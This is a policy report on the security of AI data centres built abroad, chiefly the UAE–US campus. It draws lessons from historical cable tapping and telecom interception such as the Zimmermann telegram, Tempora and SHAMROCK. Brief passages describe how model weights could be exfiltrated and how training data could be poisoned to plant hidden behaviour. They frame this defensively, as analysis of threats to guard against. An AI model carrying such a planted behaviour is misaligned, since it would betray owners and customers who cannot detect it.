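# Lessons from Cable Tapping and Telecom Interception for Securing AI Computing Abroad

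## AI computing abroad and what has to be protected

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips with their power supply and cooling. Some companies run their models in data centres outside their home country. They depend on foreign land, electricity and telecom operators, and often reach their machines over undersea cables. States have intercepted traffic on such cables since the age of the telegraph. They have also obtained access at landing stations, the buildings where undersea cables come ashore and join the land network, and have altered or exploited telecom equipment in use in other countries. This history is the closest precedent for what may happen to AI computing abroad, but it is an imperfect guide because much of what a data centre holds hardly ever travels over a cable.

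### Who builds abroad, and why

Most AI computing is still in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and about 18% is in all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what they owned abroad.

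The biggest project outside the United States is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles, built by the Emirati AI company G42 and run in partnership with several American companies. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the official site of UAE President Mohamed bin Zayed, G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco provides network security. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* adds that G42 probably also owns the chips, with OpenAI using them.

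The project has moved beyond announcements. The UAE's embassy in Washington said in May 2026 that the United States had approved the export of thousands of advanced chips the previous November and that the first batch had arrived, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the full plan, were complete. Epoch AI projects that the first gigawatt will be finished in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. The layout of the rest is uncertain. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on unnamed officials and executives, reports that the Emirati authorities are leaning towards a network of smaller sites across the country after Iran's strikes on Gulf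 data centres. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, the project will need more cable between its sites.

Other deals divide the roles differently, and for security this division matters more than the size of the investment. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four such deals. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati company, in 2024 and runs its own cloud inside G42's buildings. This is close to colocation, in which several companies rent space for their servers in one data centre. Microsoft administers the machines, while G42 controls physical access to them. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon's cloud division plans to operate the cloud systems of an "AI Zone" together with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company. HUMAIN also intends to run a separate set of Nvidia-equipped sites alone, where it would both administer the machines and control physical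 access.

Companies build AI data centres abroad partly for speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that a year's delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the American price of power to open a year sooner. But the same model ranks the United States alongside the UAE at the top of its list of countries, so speed alone cannot explain a move to the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a grid connection takes years in some parts of the United States and that some counties have halted new data centres altogether, while Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive siting rules and capital from their sovereign wealth funds. Being close to users also matters, but only for answering their requests, since training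 can take place almost anywhere.

The UAE wants American chips to help make its economy less dependent on oil. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. According to Chavez, the US government wants the Gulf's digital infrastructure to be built on American rather than Chinese technology.

### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer in Mumbai asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, and the model runs in Abu Dhabi. Her laptop encrypts the text before sending it, using the same kind of protocol that protects online banking. The laptop and a server at the far end agree on a secret key, so anyone between them sees only scrambled data.

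The scrambled packets cross the office network and reach her internet provider. The provider cannot read the contract, but it can see the metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content, such as sender, time and size. It usually also sees which service she is using.

From there the packets travel to a landing station on the Indian coast, where equipment merges them with many other customers' traffic and converts the combined traffic into pulses of light. The station is a convenient place to copy communications because those of thousands of people pass through a single building on land, within reach of one government. On the seabed, amplifiers strengthen the light at intervals without decoding it. The crossing takes about a hundredth of a second. The cable comes ashore at a second landing station, for example at Fujairah on the UAE's eastern coast, where another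 government has jurisdiction. Land fibre then carries the packets to the data centre, and the contract stays unreadable throughout the journey.

An encrypted request becomes readable at the first machine in the AI service that holds the decryption key, often a front-end server in the data centre itself. However, many online services place their front ends in cities near their users, or hire a specialised company to do so. The text is then briefly unencrypted there, possibly in a third country, before the service encrypts it again and sends it on to the data centre. After the front end, the request crosses the data centre's internal network, and the operator chooses whether to encrypt it there.

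The model then has to process the question. During computation, data sits unencrypted in the chip's computing cores and memory (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). Confidential computing narrows this exposure by using hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's operator. A chip with this feature can also offer attestation, a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. The processor must still work on unencrypted data at some point. The answer returns by the same route, encrypted from the front end to the laptop. Copies of the question and answer may remain in the operator's logs, encrypted under keys the operator holds.

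Someone tapping the cable therefore gets metadata and encrypted text, while someone intercepting inside the service gets the contract itself. An agency can still store the encrypted text in the hope of breaking the encryption years later. This is the reason for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attack by quantum computers.

### Weights, pipelines and traffic

The lawyer's contract is an example of inference traffic, which consists of the prompts sent to a running model and the answers it returns. A data centre abroad may also hold two quite different things that an intruder could want.

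Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out for protection because they condense the data, computing and improvements in method that went into the model. RAND cited an estimated cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, and less than half a cent for having such a model process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Both figures are old, but they show how much a thief saves by paying only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the thief can run it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

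The defender has one advantage in the size of a leading model's weights, which fill terabytes. A single terabyte takes about 13 minutes to leave a building over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but about three months over one of 1 megabit per second. An egress limit therefore slows theft by capping how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. The owner also needs to deliver the weights only once for each version of the model, and afterwards they can stay on the machines that run it.

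The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and saved intermediate versions that produce a model. Its parts are harder to contain. The intermediate versions are themselves weights and just as large, but the know-how is compact and easy to carry away. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of it. An intruder may also choose to alter the pipeline instead of copying it. By adding false examples to the training data or changing the code, they can plant a hidden behaviour in the finished model, which the owner will keep using unaware. Such tampering leaves the owner and every customer unable to rely on the model, while theft deprives the owner of exclusivity.

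Unlike model weights, which are large stored files, inference traffic consists of small messages sent day and night. A prompt may be a few kilobytes. Interception harms users first, since their prompts may contain legal problems, medical worries or government business, and the harm grows with each day it continues. It can also harm the AI company, because an outsider who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation.

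Of the three, inference traffic most resembles the telephone calls and emails in the historical cases, and the lessons of those cases apply to it almost unchanged. They apply less well to weights stored in a guarded building. Brookings notes that intelligence services have targeted telecommunications abroad for decades, but that the amount of value concentrated in a single AI facility is new, as is the speed with which its loss could become a strategic disadvantage.

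### Who might intercept

Four kinds of state could be on the other end of the tap, and they differ in what they can reach without breaking in.

The host state is the country where the data centre or cable station is located. It licenses the telecom operators, polices the site and writes the law. Most telecom networks contain lawful interception functions, which let authorities tap named users under legal authority. Some governments also keep direct access, a standing connection to a network that bypasses the operator's control. Brookings warns that host governments may also have powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' legal and intelligence frameworks do not always fit American interests. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. These ties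 are not evidence of a plan to intercept, but they mean that a contract with G42 as landlord offers little protection against the state.

Another state may gain access to a data center with the host country's help. The host provides territory and legal powers, while its partner provides equipment, money or a share of the intelligence collected. The AI company may have judged the host trustworthy without considering the partner.

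Other states can act without the host by tapping a cable at sea or in a country it passes through, breaking into an operator's network remotely, or recruiting an employee. They have no legal authority at the site and must stay hidden, so they can lose their access if they are discovered, whereas a host may keep its access.

The last possibility is the home state of an equipment supplier. A government may press a manufacturer under its jurisdiction, or interfere with the goods without the manufacturer's knowledge. Either method produces a supply-chain compromise, which is the alteration of equipment or software before or during delivery to its user. American policy in the Gulf has focused on this risk from China, and Chavez records that G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its systems. But the chips and network equipment at Stargate UAE come from American companies,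 and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. An Emirati official who sends prompts there has reason to count the United States among the possible interceptors.

One state can fill several of these roles, and a defence against one may do nothing about another. For example, encryption can prevent a submarine crew from reading the traffic on a cable they tap, but it does not limit the landlord's access to the building.

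### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a system needs depends on who is trying to get in. A 2024 RAND report defines a scale of security levels, each based on the strongest class of attacker that a system can likely withstand. The AI industry has largely adopted the report's vocabulary.

| Level | Attack the system can likely withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
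| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | Skilled individuals; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies; operations that the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Costly, tailored operations that even the most advanced states mount infrequently |

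RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords to military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, and each level includes everything in the levels below. "Eavesdropping and wiretaps" is only one of the 38 methods, so there is much else to guard against. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about strong ones, so SL4 and SL5 are less well supported than the lower levels.

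The scale has two limits that matter for computing abroad. First, it measures only protection against the theft of weights. RAND left out tampering with training data and did not try to rate the privacy of users' prompts, so a site could reach a high level and still expose its inference traffic. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built a parallel five-level scale for know-how.) Second, RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND cautions that organisations will have a "significantly harder time" than the analysis implies if they are based where intelligence services use state power for operations on their own soil. The same reasoning applies to a company that places its weights in such a country, so an SL4 rating earned in Virginia would not simply transfer to a site where the host government can send in the police.

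RAND also advises against judging safety by the cost of mounting an attack from scratch, because states reuse what they have already built. For example, an agency that already copies traffic at a cable landing station can keep the packets addressed to an AI data centre at very little extra cost.

In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading AI companies had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3.

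### The draft standard for SL5

RAND said its levels were benchmarks, not a complete standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has begun to write a standard for the top level. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four co-authors published version 0.1 in March 2026 and labelled it a preliminary draft. They drew on about a hundred specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The people thanked include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though being thanked does not mean they endorse the draft.

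They assume an attacker with an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and able to use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. Their list of things to protect is broader than RAND's. In addition to weights, it includes research, software, inputs that someone could use to corrupt a model, and outputs that someone could use to imitate it.

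The draft's main case is an AI company close to automating its own research. The protected network therefore has no connection to the outside world and serves development, training and the company's internal use of its models. The lawyer in Mumbai could not send a prompt to a model inside it. A foreign data centre that sells answers to the public thus differs in kind from the installation the draft describes, even if many of the individual measures would suit both.

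Version 0.1 is voluntary and covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, so that companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues list unsettled questions, including whether anybody can adequately secure a long-distance connection between protected sites against a capable state, even with several approved encryption devices in a row. Anyone planning to train models across sites in different countries would want that answered first.

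### How well attested the historical cases are

Intelligence agencies do not publish their methods, and what outsiders know about interception comes from sources of very uneven quality. This report uses four labels to distinguish these sources.

Official records are court judgments, parliamentary inquiries, declassified files and governments' public admissions. They are the safest evidence that something happened, but the institutions that issue them choose what to release and often remove technical detail first.

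The label "leaked document" covers internal papers that a government did not mean to publish. The best-known are those that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave to journalists in 2013. These papers can be very specific about programmes and partners. But they are often slides in which one office advertises its work to another, so their claims of access may overstate what the office could do.

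A forensic finding comes from engineers who examined the equipment or software. In Greece, for example, investigators discovered that intruders had altered the software in Vodafone's telephone exchanges and tapped about a hundred phones in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's. Forensic work gives strong evidence of how an intrusion operated but usually weak evidence of who was behind it.

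A contested report is a claim, generally from journalists citing unnamed people, that those involved deny and that no public evidence has settled. One example is Bloomberg's 2018 story about spy chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro, which Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied. A contested report may be true and can justify a cheap precaution, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often something happens.

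Each label applies to a single claim rather than a whole episode. In the Greek case, forensic analysis found that the software had been altered, but claims about who altered it rest on weaker sources.

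## Choosing which work to run in which country

Choosing a site is the first security decision because it determines which government can enter the building and which others can copy traffic on its way there. Companies usually choose a site based on price, power and speed, and their security staff then have to work with that choice. The history of the telegraph shows how much the choice can affect security.

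### Britain's cables and the Zimmermann telegram

In the 1890s, British companies and government departments owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea telegraph cables. The government feared that a foreign power could cut cables or read its messages wherever the cables landed on foreign soil, so it pressed for routes that landed only on British territory. In 1902, a Pacific cable from Canada to Australia and New Zealand, by way of small islands under British rule, completed the route around the world. The network was called the All Red Line because maps showed the empire in red. In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, estimated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

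Germany had far fewer cables, and its main ones passed through the English Channel. In the early hours of 5 August 1914, just after Britain entered the war, the British cable ship *Alert* cut five of them. German diplomats then had to reach the Americas by radio, which anyone with a receiver could record, or ask neutral countries to carry their messages. Sweden slipped German telegrams in among its own. The United States let German diplomats send coded messages over its diplomatic line from Berlin, in the hope of helping peace talks. Both neutral routes ran over cables that Britain could tap.

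On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used the American line to send his ambassador in Washington a telegram to forward to Mexico. It proposed an alliance if the United States entered the war, and promised Mexico support in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, had partly read it by the next day. Britain did not want to admit that it was reading American diplomatic traffic, so it obtained a second copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City and let Washington believe the leak had happened there. American newspapers printed the text on 1 March, and Congress declared war on 6 April. German submarine attacks were also pushing the country toward war.

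The case rests on official records, since the British and American archives have both released their copies of the telegram. The sender was in Berlin and the first recipient was in Washington, but Britain, which lay on the route and owned neither end, intercepted the message. Britain had also helped create this opportunity by destroying routes whose traffic it could not read. Its position on the route gave it only the chance to intercept the telegram, and it could use what it intercepted because the German code was weak. Modern encryption is far stronger.

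### What each kind of work exposes

Brookings argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. Four kinds of workload make up most of what an AI company might place abroad.

Serving older models to local users is the least sensitive work. A model counts as old here once a comparable one is free to download. Serving the newest models puts the company's most valuable finished product in the data center. Research inference is the company's own use of its models, often unreleased ones, to write code, produce training data and judge experiments. Full training creates a new model from scratch.

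Suppose an American company rents a data hall in Abu Dhabi from a local landlord, and an intruder gains lasting access to the hall's storage and internal network. The building, guards and cables are the same in each case, but the company runs different work there.

| Work in the hall | Weights | Training pipeline | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models for local users | A model with free equivalents | Nothing | Local users' prompts and answers |
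| Newest models for users | The current best product | Nothing | Prompts and answers, perhaps from several countries |
| Research inference | Often an unreleased model | Research code, new training data and test results, in part | The company's own research questions |
| Full training | Every saved version, including the last | Nearly all of it, open to copying and tampering | Little from users |

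Moving older models abroad protects the company far better than its customers. An intruder gains almost nothing from an older model's weights, but local users, such as a ministry asking confidential questions, lose as much privacy as they would with the newest model.

Research inference exposes nearly as much as training does, but this is easy to miss because a contract may call it simply "inference", the same word used for running a public chatbot. Brookings groups research inference with training when listing the facilities with the gravest risks. A company that promises its board or its government to do "only inference" abroad should specify whose prompts it will process there.

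The workloads also differ in how much data has to leave the data hall. A million text answers an hour, at 4 kilobytes each, need a connection of only about 9 megabits per second. If the company capped outgoing data at that rate, a thief would need about three weeks to send out 2 terabytes of weights, even after displacing every legitimate answer. With training, there is no such difference in size between legitimate traffic and theft, because the company has to send the finished model home at least once, and that transfer is as large as a theft of the weights would be.

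Training and serving a model also differ in how many copies of the weights they require. A company can train a model in a single building, but if it serves the model from ten countries, it keeps the weights in at least ten buildings, and a thief can target the least secure. The company can avoid this by keeping its newest weights at home and having foreign users send their prompts there. Abu Dhabi is more than 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, so light in a fibre needs at least a tenth of a second for the return trip, and somewhat more along real cables. Few people would notice that delay in a written answer that takes several seconds to appear, but it would bother someone talking to the model aloud. An Emirati user's prompts would also cross several countries' territory or landing stations on the way to Virginia, whereas a local server would keep them within the UAE. Keeping the weights at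 home therefore gives more states the chance to copy users' traffic, and the company has to rely on encryption to make those copies useless.

My working order would be too neat if every host were alike, but the differences in the table do support a default.

A company can run older models in most countries where it is willing to do business. It should run its newest models abroad only where the data hall is as hard to enter as the one at home, and it should keep training and research inference at home unless it would trust the host country with the results.

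### What American law required and what it requires now

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate where model weights could be kept. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS reasoned that thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, but it accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

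The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted models with published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one, even above that threshold. Using a model remotely required no new licence. The rule thus drew much the same line between old and new models as the comparison above.

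For the hall in Abu Dhabi, the need for a licence would have depended on who held the weights. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed allies store weights in most countries without an individual licence. They first had to make sure that the facility met requirements for chip and data security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The UAE was not among the 18, so an Emirati company would have needed a licence to hold the same weights.

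None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, saying it would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In May 2026 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The diffusion rule stayed on the books until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal also removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

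American rules now apply mainly to chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on 10 July, sets the main terms for the UAE. It lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence, along with eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its affiliate Core42 can do the same until 6 April 2027, by which time they must become American companies or apply again. Other recipients in the UAE still need a licence or an approval of their own.

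Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticises the rule for giving the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. The rule is narrower than that, since it excludes state-owned companies it does not name and sets an end date for G42's approval. But the criticism is strong on security. The licences Washington granted in November 2025 for G42's first chips carried security and reporting conditions, and such conditions don't bind a recipient that needs no licence.

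They also warned that Chinese companies could now rent computing power in the UAE. The November rule partly addresses this. For years BIS had held that renting out a computer remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US if the exporter files reports.

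The agreement between the two governments may contain further conditions, but little of it is public. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the May 2025 announcements, cited reports that the UAE could buy 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. It could not establish what security measures the United States would demand or who would have remote access. An American company on the July list can therefore put its newest model in Abu Dhabi without meeting any published export condition designed to protect the weights, and it is largely up to the company whether to do so.

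### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power loss, and said water from the fire-suppression systems had caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site had supported American military and intelligence work. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, according to Just Security, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

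Stargate UAE may be attacked next. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named it as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The redesign that The Straits Times reported would spread the campus over several places. Officials are also considering building some halls underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The plans also include interceptors against drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. The details of the redesign come from the same unnamed sources.

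A state that wants to spy on a data centre needs the servers running, customers using them and an operator who suspects nothing. Iran had no such interest in Amazon's data centres and could gain from the damage alone. The UAE, by contrast, has strong reasons as host and investor to keep Stargate running, and it could only listen to the site while it runs. Its air defences are not evidence of whether it would respect the privacy of the data inside.

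The two dangers can call for opposite measures. Spreading a service over five sites means that one missile stops only a fifth of it, but if each site holds the newest weights, a thief can try five buildings and tap the cables between them. Older models are much better suited to this arrangement because the company loses little if someone copies them. An attack can also help a listener elsewhere, as the cable cutting of 1914 did. When a site goes down, its customers' traffic moves to another site, perhaps through a country that the company never assessed. The company would do well to choose the fallback site and the route to it in advance.

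### Whether to build abroad at all

The first reason to run AI computing abroad is electricity. Around the end of 2024, the news outlet Transformer cited a forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only about 30. The Gulf states had a record of building power plants quickly.

Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE, only about two months less than in the United States, according to Just Security. Its analysis found that building in the UAE became less profitable than building in the United States under three assumptions: a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment a year. A company that accepts greater security risks in the Gulf to save time should check whether building there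 is still faster.

Being close to users is a reason only for serving models abroad, while the argument from alliances is broader. The July rule describes the UAE as a military partner against Iran and a source of more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Supporters of the 2025 deals said the deals drew the Gulf away from China. They argued in part that China would supply the chips if America did not. This was doubtful in 2025. Just Security pointed out that the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips.

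Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that companies should expect model weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, added that the United States is less able to investigate and prevent theft there. The host country also gains leverage as the investment grows. It could use its legal powers, hold up payments or even try to seize the chips, and Brookings observes that the cost of moving would make this leverage hard to escape.

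A server abroad is exposed to remote intruders, as it would be in the United States, and also to a host government that controls the land, the police and often the landlord. A foreign site usually adds another copy of the weights as well. American sites are not safe either. The Chinese hacking campaign known as Salt Typhoon penetrated several American telecom operators without any host government's help, and a remote intruder may not care whether a badly protected server is in Virginia or Abu Dhabi. How much the added risks of a foreign site matter depends on security in the United States. If a foreign intelligence service can already copy the newest weights from Virginia, keeping them out of Abu Dhabi gives no protection against that service.

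## Judging what the host government and its partners can reach

A company building abroad needs to know what the host state can reach without breaking in. Part of the answer is in published law. The rest is in licence conditions, orders that staff are forbidden to mention, standing connections to the network and agreements with other states, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to discover.

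### What the published law allows

Britain is the best-documented example, because leaked papers, a parliamentary inquiry and a court judgment all describe how its agencies used one law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which governed interception until a 2016 Act replaced it. The Global Network Initiative's *Provision of Real-time Lawful Interception Assistance* (2017), a summary supplied by the mobile operator Vodafone, sets out the rules for warrants. An ordinary warrant had to name one person or one set of premises. For "external" communications, those sent or received outside the British Isles, a minister could authorise interception without naming anybody. No judge took part in either decision. If the lawyer in Mumbai had sent her contract to a model in London, her prompt would have been external.

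The Act also let officials serve a notice demanding the decryption key to protected data from anyone they believed held it, and a person who knowingly refused risked prison. An AI company whose British staff could decrypt customers' prompts would have had to plan for such a notice, even if its encryption kept outsiders out.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, copied traffic from undersea cables in an operation called Tempora, according to documents that Snowden leaked. By 2012 it had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables, could process data from at least 46 of them at a time and was handling 600 million "telephone events" a day, according to documents that The Independent described. It kept content for three days and metadata for 30, so analysts could look back at earlier traffic, according to an interview on a blog of the London university LSE. Rules that the government disclosed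 in court allowed it to keep unanalysed material from bulk warrants for much longer, normally up to two years, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). An assessor should plan for the legal maximum, since an agency can change its practice without telling anyone.

The British government neither confirmed nor denied that Tempora existed, but it let a committee of Parliament describe bulk interception in general terms. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (2015) puts the number of "bearers", the channels that fibre-optic cables carry, at about 100,000. GCHQ could have reached a small percentage of them. Because processing the data takes so many resources, GCHQ used only a very small percentage of the bearers it could reach, choosing the ones most likely to carry threats to national security.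 It then filtered the traffic on those bearers and read a tiny fraction of it. The committee concluded that this was not blanket surveillance.

That may be right for the general public, but it offers little reassurance to an AI company. A data centre has a handful of known connections, and an agency that chooses which bearers to tap by expected value would probably rank a leading AI site's connections near the top.

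Telecom operators also helped GCHQ. According to leaked documents reported by The Intercept (2014), the British operator Cable & Wireless told the agency about new opportunities to tap traffic. A GCHQ employee worked inside the company as a full-time project manager from February 2009, and the government paid the company more than £5 million as part of an annual lease. Cable & Wireless also appears to have helped GCHQ reach a competitor's cable in Cornwall, owned by India's Reliance Communications. Vodafone, which bought Cable & Wireless in 2012, replied that it gave no "direct access" to its cables and did no more than the law required. If the documents are accurate, an AI company could vet its own telecom supplier thoroughly and still be exposed by another operator on the same stretch of coast.

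In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Britain's bulk interception regime under the 2000 Act had violated the right to privacy. Its press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), lists three defects: a minister rather than an independent body authorised the warrants, the applications did not include the categories of search terms, and analysts needed no prior internal approval for search terms tied to a named person. The court would allow bulk interception if independent checks applied from the first authorisation to a review afterwards. The ruling came nearly eight years after the campaigners and journalists first applied to the court in September 2013, and by then the law was no longer in force. A company whose prompts an agency is copying therefore cannot count on a court to stop the copying in time.

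### Licences, secret orders and quiet requests

Many countries require telecom operators to support interception as a condition of their licence. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure Report* (2015), which covers 28 countries, explains that operators must install the means for authorities to tap their networks quickly on receipt of a lawful demand. An operator that refuses can lose its licence, and its local employees may face prison. These conditions also affect an AI company that rents a line from the operator, even though the company never agreed to them, so an assessor should ask to see the licence as well as the law.

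Some orders to operators are secret. Under Britain's Telecommunications Act 1984, a minister could give an operator any general directions that seemed necessary for national security and forbid the operator to disclose them. The public did not learn that the intelligence agencies used the Act until 2015, when the Intelligence and Security Committee reported it.

Secrecy also applies inside the company. At Vodafone, a few security-cleared employees in each country handle the authorities' demands. National law forbids them to discuss a demand with their managers. They process it without knowing its purpose and cannot tell whether the agency is acting for another government. A country manager who honestly assures an AI company that nobody taps its line may therefore be wrong.

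A government may not need a legal order to get access. In August 1945, as wartime censorship ended, the US Army wanted to keep reading foreign telegrams and sent two representatives to the telegraph companies in New York. According to the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into American intelligence in 1975 and 1976, an ITT official "very definitely and finally refused". The representatives won over Western Union, then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT agreed, and so did RCA, even though the companies' lawyers had all advised against it.

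The executives wanted protection from prosecution. In 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, gave it to ITT and RCA on the president's behalf, but he warned that he could not bind his successors. The following year his office asked Congress to change the law to make the arrangement legal. The proposal never reached a vote on the Senate floor, but the arrangement continued.

The programme, code-named SHAMROCK, ran until May 1975. RCA and ITT handed over virtually all their international telegrams, and Western Union handed over some of its own. In the programme's last years, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month without warrants. According to the Church Committee (1975), the companies had understood at the outset that the government would use only the messages of foreign targets. In the 1960s RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape, which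 let the NSA sort telegrams electronically and pick out those of Americans on its watch lists. No company official could recall asking what the agency did with the material.

None of the three could find a written agreement either. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, L. Britt Snider, the committee lawyer who investigated the programme, recounts an interview with Louis Tordella, the NSA's longtime deputy director. Tordella said that a single lower-level manager looked after SHAMROCK and that he himself sometimes heard nothing about it for years.

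NSA documents show that in February 1968 a Western Union vice president discovered the company's SHAMROCK arrangement by coming across the agency's microfilm camera in the transmission room. Staff asked the courier who collected the film what the basis for the arrangement was. He said he was from the Department of Defense and did not know. The NSA kept receiving copies of all telegrams to one country until 1972, when company officials discovered the arrangement again and stopped it. An assessor would have missed SHAMROCK by only interviewing executives and reading contracts, but might have found it by walking through the facility and asking what each machine was for.

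### Direct access

A government with direct access to an operator's network needs neither a cooperative executive nor an order for each target. Vodafone disclosed in June 2014 that governments had such access in "a small number" of the 29 countries covered by its first report. *Vodafone's Transparency Report* (2014), by the human rights institute IHRB, attributes the usual figure of "about six" to The Guardian, not Vodafone. It adds that the company reportedly withheld the countries' names because it feared retaliation against its staff. *Listening in* (Cottrell 2014) cites industry sources who told The Guardian that agencies sometimes put their own equipment in Vodafone's data centres or rerouted traffic through government servers.

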